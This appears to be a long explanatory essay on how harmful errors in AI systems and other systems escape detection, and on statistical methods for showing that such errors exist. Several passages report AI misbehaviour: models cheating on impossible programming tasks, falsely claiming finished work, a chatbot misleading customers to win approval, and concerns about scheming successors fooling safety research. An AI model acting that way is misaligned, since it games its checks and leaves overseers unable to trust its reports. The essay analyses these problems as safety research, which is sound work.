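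The skeptic could use Christiano's work on the *low-stakes setting* to state this argument mathematically, although Christiano doesn't draw the skeptic's conclusion. In this setting, a few bad decisions do very little harm, and only the AI's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it matters. The setting excludes, for example, an AI that could seize control or corrupt its own training before anyone had time to respond.

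His formal version compares the AI with an *aligned* one, which acts as people would want. It uses the following symbols:

- T is the total number of decisions, and t is the position of one decision in the sequence.
- Uₜ(y) is the expected value of the future if the AI gives output y at decision t and is aligned from then on.
- ρ is a limit on how much a single decision can matter, meaning the largest possible difference between Uₜ(y) and Uₜ(y′) for any two outputs y and y′.
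- k is the delay in learning. A model that makes one decision may have been trained only on data from k decisions earlier.

The goal is for the AI's total value to fall short of the aligned AI's by no more than an amount of order

ρk√T.

"Of order" means the true limit may be this quantity multiplied by some constant. We can imagine a sequence in which every decision is aligned, then replace those decisions one at a time with what the AI actually does. Each replacement adds Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ) to the shortfall, where y*ₜ is the aligned output and yₜ is the actual one. Machine learning researchers call the total *regret*.

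This result is attractive because the limit grows only with the square root of the number of decisions. Suppose ρ = 1, k = 10 and the constant is 1. Over a million decisions, the limit is 10 × 1,000 = 10,000, or an average of 0.01 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is 100,000, or 0.001 per decision. The AI may do badly whenever it meets something new, but it keeps learning, and its average loss shrinks towards zero.

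Standard training methods provably achieve a bound of this kind for convex problems, a simple class that doesn't include training a neural network. Christiano gives reasons to expect something similar for neural networks, but no proof.

More importantly, the bound assumes that training scores each output by its true value, Uₜ(y), or by an estimate that is right on average. Christiano acknowledges that nobody can calculate these values, since the best decision may depend on facts that won't produce feedback for years. If the scores leave out some harm, retraining can reduce the measured regret without reducing that harm.

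Suppose an error costs 0.02 per decision and has no effect on the training signal. With the same values as before, we can compare its total cost with the bound:

| Number of decisions | Bound with a correct objective | Added cost of the invisible error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 250,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |

At first the invisible error is the smaller problem. It is small, at 2% of the largest loss a single decision can cause. But the total loss from it grows in proportion to the number of decisions, equalling the bound after 250,000 decisions and reaching twice the bound after a million. More data doesn't help, because outputs with and without the error get the same score. If the faulty outputs score slightly better, as when the shopping chatbot pleased customers by misleading them, training will make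 the error more common.

Christiano studied this setting to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, but he thinks the setting could still be very dangerous. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If humans can't understand what the AI is doing, the situation can still get steadily worse without any single step looking like a disaster.

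The skeptic is right about some errors. If the AI's doses doubled the number of deaths to 2,000 a year, the hospital would almost certainly investigate and might well find the cause. But when the doses cause thirty extra deaths, the AI is trained on the clinicians' approval, which is the same for a safe dose as for a fatal one. If nothing else changes, the average extra risk will still be 0.3% per patient after a hundred rounds of retraining on those approvals, and by the millionth patient the doses will have killed 3,000 people.

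## How an error can cause harm that is never traced to it

Nobody may ever find out why the thirty patients died of their doses, even though each has a chart, a doctor and a death certificate, because the extra deaths may not stand out from the ordinary variation between years. In other cases the harm is help that someone never received, or the error leaves no record, or it builds up in steps too small to examine. An error can also get into the research that people rely on to find errors.

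### Thirty deaths among a thousand

The number of deaths at the hospital would vary from year to year even if nothing about the care changed. Suppose each of the 10,000 patients independently has a 10% chance of dying. The average is then 1,000 deaths a year, and the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from that average, is

√(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = √900 = 30.

The AI's doses therefore add one standard deviation to the yearly deaths. Even without the AI, the hospital would see 1,030 or more deaths in about one year in six. With the AI, it would see 1,000 or fewer in about one year in six, and the board might think the system was saving lives. Deaths in real hospitals vary more than this, because a bad flu season affects many patients at once.

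The obvious remedy is a trial that assigns patients at random to the AI's doses or the clinicians' doses. Its designers have to decide how often they will accept a false alarm (usually 5% of the time) and how likely the trial should be to detect a real difference, which statisticians call its *power*. With 80% power, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

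patients. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. For the hospital,

n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0924) / 0.003² ≈ 159,000.

At 10,000 patients a year, the hospital would need 32 years to fill both groups, and by then the doses would have killed about 477 people in the AI group. It could instead compare its records from before and after the AI arrived, but it would need nearly 16 years of records from each period, and nothing else about its patients or their treatment could change.

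The harm would be much easier to detect if the hospital knew which patients to study. Suppose all thirty extra deaths occur among 300 patients with moderately weak kidneys, so that the doses raise deaths in that group from 30 to 60 a year. A trial in such patients would need only about 200 people in each arm. But the hospital doesn't know that kidneys matter. It could search through groups defined by age, weight, other medicines and so on, though searching 100 groups that the AI doesn't affect would still produce about five false alarms.

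### The heart drugs

In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress extra heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack. Survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected that reducing the beats with drugs would save lives. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) recounts the philosopher Bennett Holman's history of how this belief took hold. The US Food and Drug Administration and the drug companies held a conference on what evidence a new drug should need for approval. Several experts doubted that fewer extra beats meant fewer deaths, but the agency accepted a reduction in extra beats as sufficient evidence.

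The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats prevented deaths. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, it began in June 1987 at 27 medical centres and planned to enrol 4,400 patients. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Doctors first gave them the drugs openly to see whether one would suppress the beats. By March 1989, one had done so for 1,727 of 2,309 patients. The trial then randomly assigned those 1,727 to the drug or a placebo, without telling them or their doctors which they had. The drug had therefore already appeared to work for everyone who took it in this second stage.

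In April 1989, the trial's organizers stopped testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the early results, and NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count of deaths. Both cover an average of ten months.

| Result | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths from any cause, 1989 | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
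| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests, 1989 | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause, 1991 | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

The organizers stopped testing the third drug, moricizine, in August 1991, again because too many patients were dying.

The drugs added nearly five deaths per hundred patients, more than fifteen times the effect of the hospital's doses. Doctors who prescribed them could still easily have missed the harm. A doctor with twenty such patients would expect 0.6 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.5 with them. After a year, 90% of patients on the drugs were alive, compared with 95% on placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). Nonfatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about as common in both groups, so doctors had little warning from the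 survivors. Patients who died often did so from the kind of heart trouble that the drug was supposed to prevent.

In the trial, 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs died. At the placebo group's death rate, about 22 would have died anyway. The comparison shows that the drugs caused about 34 of the deaths, but nobody can say which ones.

*Reporting bias in medical research* describes an earlier warning, from a 1980 trial of a related drug, lorcainide, in which 9 of the 49 patients who took it died, compared with one patient on placebo. The investigators attributed the difference to chance. The drug's development ended for commercial reasons, and they didn't publish the results until 1993, when they acknowledged that earlier publication might have given a warning. So a randomized trial can reveal harm that doctors miss, but people also have to believe the result and publish it.

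### Help that never arrives

When an error keeps something useful from a person, there may be no event for anyone to investigate. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found a case of this in American health care, described in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Many health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs more appointments and more attention from nurses. These programs are expensive, so the health systems use algorithms to choose whom to help. The team examined one widely used algorithm with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and those above the 55th were referred to their own doctor, who could recommend them for the program.

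The algorithm scored patients by the predicted cost of their care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting it. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

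To estimate how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The mistake was to use cost as a measure of need, so anyone who tested how well the algorithm predicted cost would have found little wrong. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059, so the predictions were about equally good for both groups.

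A Black patient with diabetes who just missed the program's threshold would have continued with her usual care. If she later had a stroke, her doctor could have attributed it to her high blood pressure. She could hardly have complained about missing a program she had never heard of.

Doctors could correct the algorithm's choices, but they did little to change the overall pattern. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the program. If doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, close enough to 19.2% that the difference could easily be chance. If they had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%.

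Obermeyer and colleagues measured who was sicker and who got help, but didn't count the strokes or deaths that better selection would have prevented. We therefore infer the harm from the general belief that such programs work. Whether there was harm also depends on the baseline, because the patients who missed out were no worse off than they would have been without the program, but many were probably worse off than they would have been with an algorithm that predicted illness.

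### Chips that miscalculate

Some errors leave nothing to investigate because the machine that makes them keeps no record of them. A chip with a manufacturing defect can repeatedly get certain calculations wrong while appearing to work normally. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022), by engineers at Meta, explains that this happens when the defect is in a part of the circuit that has no error checking. Meta (2025) adds that such errors can go unnoticed for long periods unless they produce large deviations.

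*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed recent figures, which come from Google. It estimates that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres can silently corrupt data, with rates from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven types of computer. These are lower limits, since the tests can't find every defective chip. Meta has also reported a rate of about 1,000 per million, according to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*. The industry's target is at most 100 to 500 per million for all manufacturing defects that escape testing, including those that simply crash the computer.

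Google also measured how often the defective chips produced incorrect outputs. The median for its ordinary processors was 820,000 per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days per chip. For specialized AI chips running real training jobs, the median was about one every 45 days.

Suppose a medical software company runs its service on 10,000 processors. About ten would be defective, and if each made mistakes at the median rate, together they would produce about 72 wrong results a year. Most might never affect a patient. But suppose one wrong result raises a patient's calculated dose from 40 mg to 60 mg. A pharmacist notices and reruns the calculation. This time it runs on a processor without the defect, which returns 40 mg, and she reasonably concludes that somebody mistyped the patient's weight.

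Engineers also have trouble finding faults in computer chips. When Google sent manufacturers a selection of the most interesting chips it suspected were defective, the manufacturers couldn't reproduce the fault in 36% of them, although some of those chips may not have been defective. *SDCs in the Wild*, by engineers at ByteDance, reports that standard tests missed over 60% of the defective devices they encountered while training language models.

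Mitra and colleagues describe how Google found the defective machines of one widely used type. Tests in the few days before the machines went into use caught only 12% of them. Later tests caught 29%, and investigations of crashes and other suspicious events caught 49%. Google found the remaining 10% only because programmers had built checks into important services. VentureBeat describes a case at Meta in which a database calculation wrongly returned zero, so rows went missing and data was then lost. Someone cared about those rows and eventually looked for them. If the same fault removed an old allergy from one patient's record, her doctor would probably assume she had never had one.

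### Decline in many small steps

Harm can also build up through many small steps, without any hidden defect. Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* explains why AI might cause this. AI makes it easier to improve whatever people can measure, such as the number of reported crimes. That number can fall because there are fewer crimes or because fewer people report them. For a while, people notice when a measure goes wrong and correct it. As AI systems take over more of the economy and the law, the connections become too complicated for people to work out what to correct.

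A decline can be seen without being traced, as a version of the hospital case shows. Suppose the developer updates the dosing AI every week, and each update causes one more death a year. The first update raises the death rate from 10.00% to 10.01%. By the same formula as before, detecting this would take a trial with about 141 million patients in each group, so every update passes its comparison with the previous version.

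After ten years and 520 updates, the hospital has about 1,520 deaths a year instead of 1,000. The board will certainly notice the rise, but by then the patients may also be older, half of the drugs may be new, and the clinicians who used to set doses may have retired. No single update would account for much of the rise. The board could compare the current version with the original, but only if someone had kept a copy that still worked with the new drugs.

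Christiano's essay describes a possible future. Hospital deaths are counted carefully, so I would expect a decline of this size to lead to an investigation that found at least part of the cause. The scenario is more convincing for things that nobody measures well, such as how accurately people understand the policies they vote on.

### When the safety research is wrong

In their May 2026 paper, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which AI agents help assess whether their successors are scheming. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the new system, which then helps assess the next one.

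Bowkis and colleagues consider agents that aren't scheming but still produce research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer then deploys a dangerous system with what looks to everyone like good evidence that it is safe. They set aside the possibilities that the agents might sabotage the research deliberately or that nobody might find a way to make the next system safe.

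Training on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers can see. Suppose a body of research contains 100 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 5% of the subtle ones. They find 96 errors and miss 24. Training then eliminates the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones. The reviewers now find only one error, so the research seems much better, but they still miss 19.

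AI agents may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the AI being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people can review carefully. Once they also design the measures of safety, a flaw in one measure can affect every later study that uses it.

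The assessment can also go wrong when someone combines sound papers that share an assumption. Suppose the developer starts with a 20% probability that the new system is scheming, and ten papers each report a reassuring result. Each result would occur 90% of the time if the system were safe and 30% of the time if it were scheming, so it is three times as likely from a safe system. If the results are independent, the odds of scheming fall from 1 in 4 by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which leaves a probability of about 4 in a million. If all ten results depend on the same assumption, so that they succeed or fail together, the odds fall only by a factor of 3, and the probability is still about 8%.

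In most fields, later work corrects such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think such correction works well in physics but less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In AI safety, researchers might discover the mistake from a dangerous system's behaviour after its release, when it may be too late to act. A deceptive system could also keep producing reassuring evidence, as the SmartVault's camera did after the theft.

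So far, this is mostly an argument about what could happen. As evidence that AI systems already produce misleading work, Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. The testers caught those cases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They expect errors to become harder to catch as AI systems take on harder tasks.

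Progress on several open problems would weaken the argument. If researchers could predict when an agent's skill at checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones, reviewers wouldn't have to judge every output. A better method of combining correlated evidence would solve the problem with the ten papers, and so would a single experiment that settled whether a system was scheming. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing reviewers on problems with known answers, for example by giving non-experts AI assistance with work that an expert can mark. If the non-experts found nearly all the errors, there would be less reason to expect reviewers to miss serious ones.

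The argument also depends on how much damage the first mistaken release would do. If it caused only small, visible and reversible harm, developers could learn from it as engineers normally do. I think the argument is a good reason not to treat reviewers' approval as proof of safety, but it gives no estimate of how often approved research will be wrong.

### Why incident registers miss these harms

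One way to keep track of harm from AI is to collect reports of incidents. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines an *AI incident* as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be:

- injury or harm to people's health;
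- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* more narrowly, as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

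The hospital's thirty deaths plausibly meet both definitions, since neither requires anyone to know what caused them. But a register can include only what somebody notices and reports. The OECD's monitor finds incidents by searching the news. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and generally within 15 days of learning of the incident. For deaths, a suspected link is enough and the limit is ten days, but nobody at the hospital ever suspects a link.

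The OECD's definition isn't law, and much of the European system isn't yet in operation. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. But providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. A dosing program would probably count as a medical device, and EU law already requires makers of such devices to report serious incidents when a causal link to the device is at least reasonably possible.

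Stricter reporting deadlines wouldn't solve these problems. When a harm is dilute, each death looks ordinary, and the patients whom the health-risk algorithm passed over had no incident to report. The OECD's phrase "series of events" could cover a slow decline, but someone would still have to notice that the events were connected. A short list of incidents may therefore mean that an AI system rarely causes harm, or that people rarely trace the harm it causes.

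### Inferring from the cases that came to light

The real cases described here include only errors that somebody eventually detected, because nobody can document a harm that remains untraced. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how many errors are never found. They also aren't a representative sample of hidden errors, since an error is more likely to be found if its effects are large or someone keeps unusually good records.

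But these errors were already doing harm before anyone detected them, even though qualified people were overseeing the work. The heart drugs were killing patients before the trial began, and doctors didn't know the drugs were the cause until the results were published. Each discovery also depended on something that many places don't have. The organizers of the heart trial could assign patients at random, Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to an algorithm's inputs, predictions and results, and Google has enough computers to find defects that affect one chip in a thousand. Where nobody has these advantages, similar errors could go on causing harm for much longer.

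The size of the effect also mattered. With about 730 patients in each group, the heart trial would have had only about a 5% chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 3.0% to 3.3%. A drug with that smaller effect would probably have passed, and doctors might have gone on prescribing it. Some harmful drugs, algorithms and chips probably have effects too small to be detected by the tests people ran.

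## How to show that unrecognized errors exist

Researchers discovered the harm from the heart drugs and the health-risk algorithm because somebody ran a trial or had the right records. When neither is available, they can sometimes still show that a set of outputs must contain errors, or estimate how many, without knowing which outputs are wrong. Every method for doing this assumes something about the correct answers.

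### Answers that can't both be right

Suppose an AI gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so we can tell that at least one figure is wrong without any knowledge of football. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using such contradictions to test AI systems that are better than people at a task. A *consistency check* uses related questions whose correct answers must obey a rule. If the AI's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

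The method assumes only that correct answers exist and satisfy the rule. It therefore works with any of the candidate standards, unless contradictory verdicts count as correct under that standard, as happened with Ruth's two orders of reflection.

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. Most of their positions came from the middle of master-level games and had too many pieces for a tablebase. The engine scores a position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). Some changes to a position can't affect who should win, so the score should stay the same after adjusting for whose turn it is. The table gives the share of positions in which the score changed anyway.

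| Change to the position | Positions tested | Score changed by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the White and Black pieces | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

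Large contradictions were rare but could be serious. In a position from one master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move was played, the engine put Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program designed to look for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random testing did, so a low failure rate in random tests doesn't mean that failures are hard to find.

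Fluri and colleagues tested forecasting with 380 questions about future events, most from an existing dataset, and put 1,220 variants of them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. When they asked for the probability of an event and of its opposite, which should add up to 100%, GPT-4 contradicted itself strongly on 10.9% of pairs and GPT-3.5 on 52.6%. On a harder check that used conditional probabilities, the rates were 58.8% for GPT-4 and 68.6% for GPT-3.5. Telling GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite reduced its strong contradictions on the opposite pairs from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong contradictions between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

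Lawyers and judges often disagree about the right decision in a case, but some pairs of decisions cannot both be right. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then altered each suspect's criminal record and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Each of those pairs contains an error, even if nobody knows whether the suspect deserved bail.

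### Consistent and wrong

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found that more consistent forecasters are usually more accurate. They measured inconsistency by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, if a forecaster gives both main US parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency, a gambler can bet against both and profit whoever wins. They also point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question will never contradict itself about an event and its opposite, even though its answers are uninformative.

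Paleka and colleagues compared this profit with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), where lower is better. On questions from forecasting websites, the profit on a check of conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score across the forecasters they tested. But on questions taken from news articles, the correlation for the check on events and their opposites was −0.36, so forecasters with more contradictions tended to be slightly more accurate. They also adjusted one model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the targeted checks, but not reliably more accurate.

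More recent models are much more consistent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on problems with known probabilities. A model might read an inspection log and estimate the chance that a machine will show a certain symptom. In separate conversations, it estimates the chance of each possible fault and the chance of the symptom given each fault. These answers should satisfy

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z), summed over the possible faults z,

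where X is the symptom. If the model thinks there is a 70% chance of a fault that produces the symptom 20% of the time, and a 30% chance of one that produces it 80% of the time, its direct answer should be 0.14 + 0.24 = 38%.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave direct answers that were closest to their own calculated ones, differing by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Within every model, larger contradictions went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62), so contradictions are a useful warning sign even when nobody knows the answer. But on items where GPT-6.1 Sol was almost perfectly consistent, its average error was still equivalent to about 6 percentage points for a probability near 50%.

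Removing contradictions can make forecasts worse. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a small language model to reconcile related forecasts by GPT-5.1. The small model, which could read the reasoning behind each forecast, reduced contradictions by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Another language model, without this training, removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. When Yuan and colleagues hid GPT-5.1's reasoning from their own model, the improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7%. A contradiction between two forecasts shows that at least one needs to change, but we need other information to decide which.

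A system can also avoid contradictions by hardly answering. In *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-3B had few logical violations but committed to almost no answers, while TinyLlama committed to many and had the most violations. Passing a consistency check is also weaker evidence that the answers are right once developers train on that check. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes training of this kind, in which a model is penalized for incoherent probabilities. This needs no answer key and could well improve the model.

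At the hospital, a consistency check could expose the programmer's mistake with pounds and kilograms. A tester would enter the same patient's weight in both units and get two different doses. The tester could also check that the AI never prescribes a higher dose to a patient with weaker kidneys, other things being equal. An AI that wrongly treats 30 as the danger threshold for clearance passes both checks, because it makes the same mistake with every patient.

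### Withholding the answer

Researchers can also use questions whose answers they know, withhold those answers from the evaluators, and count how many wrong outputs the evaluators accept. Huang and colleagues did this with their planted claims. The method assumes that the researchers' answers are correct.

Wen and colleagues (2024) used this approach to study training on human approval and found that evaluators accepted a larger share of the model's wrong answers after the training. The shopping chatbot that misled its customers shows the same tendency, though its evaluator was an AI.

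Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked whether more time and internet access would help evaluators. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave their own estimate, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Its actual accuracy was 75%.

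Doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have gained confidence whenever they confirmed any of the AI's claims, including claims that didn't settle the question. The effect remained in a later group who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Participants' final answers were about 74% accurate, no better than if they had accepted everything the AI told them. A separate group of ten people who never saw the AI's answers scored 73%.

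In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 directly. Those who had first read its arguments for both possible answers did better when the AI's preferred answer was wrong, but they did no better overall. Some participants caught wrong answers by getting the AI to contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this won't work on a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

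The AI systems in these experiments date from 2023, but evaluators have missed errors in more recent studies too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes had defects that caused no visible failure. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

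*EduPanel* (2026) tested experts on an AI system that assesses teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in its assessments, and objected to 10% of the correct ones. If they reviewed 1,000 outputs at these rates, and 50 were wrong, they would catch 22 errors and miss 28. They would also object to 95 correct outputs, so most of their objections would be mistaken.

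AI evaluators can also miss many failures. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared automatic evaluators' verdicts with people's on 120 attempts by AI agents to complete a task. One AI judge passed 39.9% of the attempts that people had marked as failures, and failed only 1.8% of those that people had passed. This may be partly because 57 of the 120 records were too long for the judge to read in full.

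In all these studies somebody could judge the answers, so the evaluators' mistakes could be recognized, even though the evaluators didn't recognize them. To apply a figure such as 44% elsewhere, we have to assume that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. The hospital could add some tenfold overdoses to its list of prescriptions and find that clinicians catch nearly all of them, but it would learn very little about whether they would object to 40 mg for a patient with a clearance of 38. Nobody would think of planting that dose, because nobody knows it is an error.

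### What two reviewers have in common

Suppose two pharmacists separately check the same prescriptions. One finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The first pharmacist found 10 of the second one's 15, which suggests that she finds about two-thirds of all errors. If her 20 errors are two-thirds of the total, there are about

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

errors. Together the pharmacists found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so about five remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

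The calculation doesn't require a complete answer key, but the errors on each list have to be real. It also assumes that one reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other found it. In practice, some errors are easier for everyone to see. Suppose there are 100 errors, 20 obvious and 80 subtle, and each reviewer finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones.

| Kind of error | Number | Found by each reviewer | Found by both |
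| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious | 20 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Subtle | 80 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 100 | 26 | 17 |

The estimate is 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40 errors. The two reviewers have found 35 between them, so they will think they have missed about five, when they have missed 65. The estimate is too low because both reviewers find the same obvious errors, which makes their lists overlap heavily.

Errors that neither reviewer could detect don't affect the estimate, which would still be 40 if we added another thousand of them to the table. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* describes a real blind spot of this kind. One evaluator checked whether an agent had changed a record when it was supposed to, but not whether the change was right. It missed 29 faulty attempts, and in 25 of them the agent had made the expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. A second evaluator built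 on the same principle would miss those 25 too.

The estimate can also be too high. If one pharmacist looks mainly for arithmetic mistakes and the other for dangerous combinations of drugs, they might find only two of the same errors, and the same formula would give 20 × 15 / 2 = 150. Reviewers with different skills are still the better choice, because together they find more errors and are less likely to miss the same ones. For example, the AI-assisted review of FrontierMath found many errors that earlier expert reviewers had apparently missed.

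The hospital's clinicians approve every dose, so each finds zero errors, and the number of errors they find in common is also zero. The formula then gives 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. Adding more reviewers who approve everything wouldn't give the hospital an estimate.

### Error rates without an answer key

Sometimes nobody can confirm whether the errors that reviewers report are real. Doctors face the same problem when they compare two tests for a disease without knowing for certain who is ill. In 1980, the statisticians Hui and Walter showed that doctors can still estimate both tests' error rates if they give the tests to two groups of people with different rates of illness.

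The same method works for two reviewers and two batches of AI outputs. In this invented example, each batch has 1,000 outputs:

| Batch | Both object | Only reviewer A objects | Only reviewer B objects | Neither objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 57 | 113 | 93 | 737 |
| Second | 198 | 182 | 102 | 518 |

There are six unknowns: the share of wrong outputs in each batch, how often each reviewer objects to a wrong output, and how often each objects to a right one. Each row contains three independent figures, since the fourth follows from the total of 1,000, so the table supplies the six equations we need. The solution is that 10% of the first batch and 40% of the second are wrong. Reviewer A objects to 80% of wrong outputs, B objects to 60%, and each objects to 10% of right ones. We can check this against the 57 outputs in the first batch to which both object:

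100 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 900 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 48 + 9 = 57.

The method depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that each reviewer performs equally well on both batches. The second, called conditional independence, is that B is no more or less likely to object to an output when A does, both among the wrong outputs and among the right ones.

The equations have a second solution, in which 90% of the first batch and 60% of the second are wrong, and the reviewers mostly object to outputs that are right. Both solutions fit the figures equally well, so to choose the first we have to assume that the reviewers do better than chance, as we did for the jury theorem.

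More fundamentally, the method divides the outputs into two classes that explain the reviewers' objections, and we interpret those classes as "right" and "wrong". Suppose that 100 of the 900 outputs classed as right in the first batch are wrong but look right to both reviewers. The figures in the table don't change, so the estimated error rate is still 10%, although the true rate is 20%.

### Limits instead of estimates

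In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) use weaker assumptions and get limits on accuracy instead of exact estimates. They consider tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive, where several people label each item and nobody knows the true labels.

Their first result limits how accurate the people can be. If two people often disagree, they can't both usually be right. With K people, their average accuracy is at most

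U = √[(1/K²) × Σ P(i and j give the same label)],

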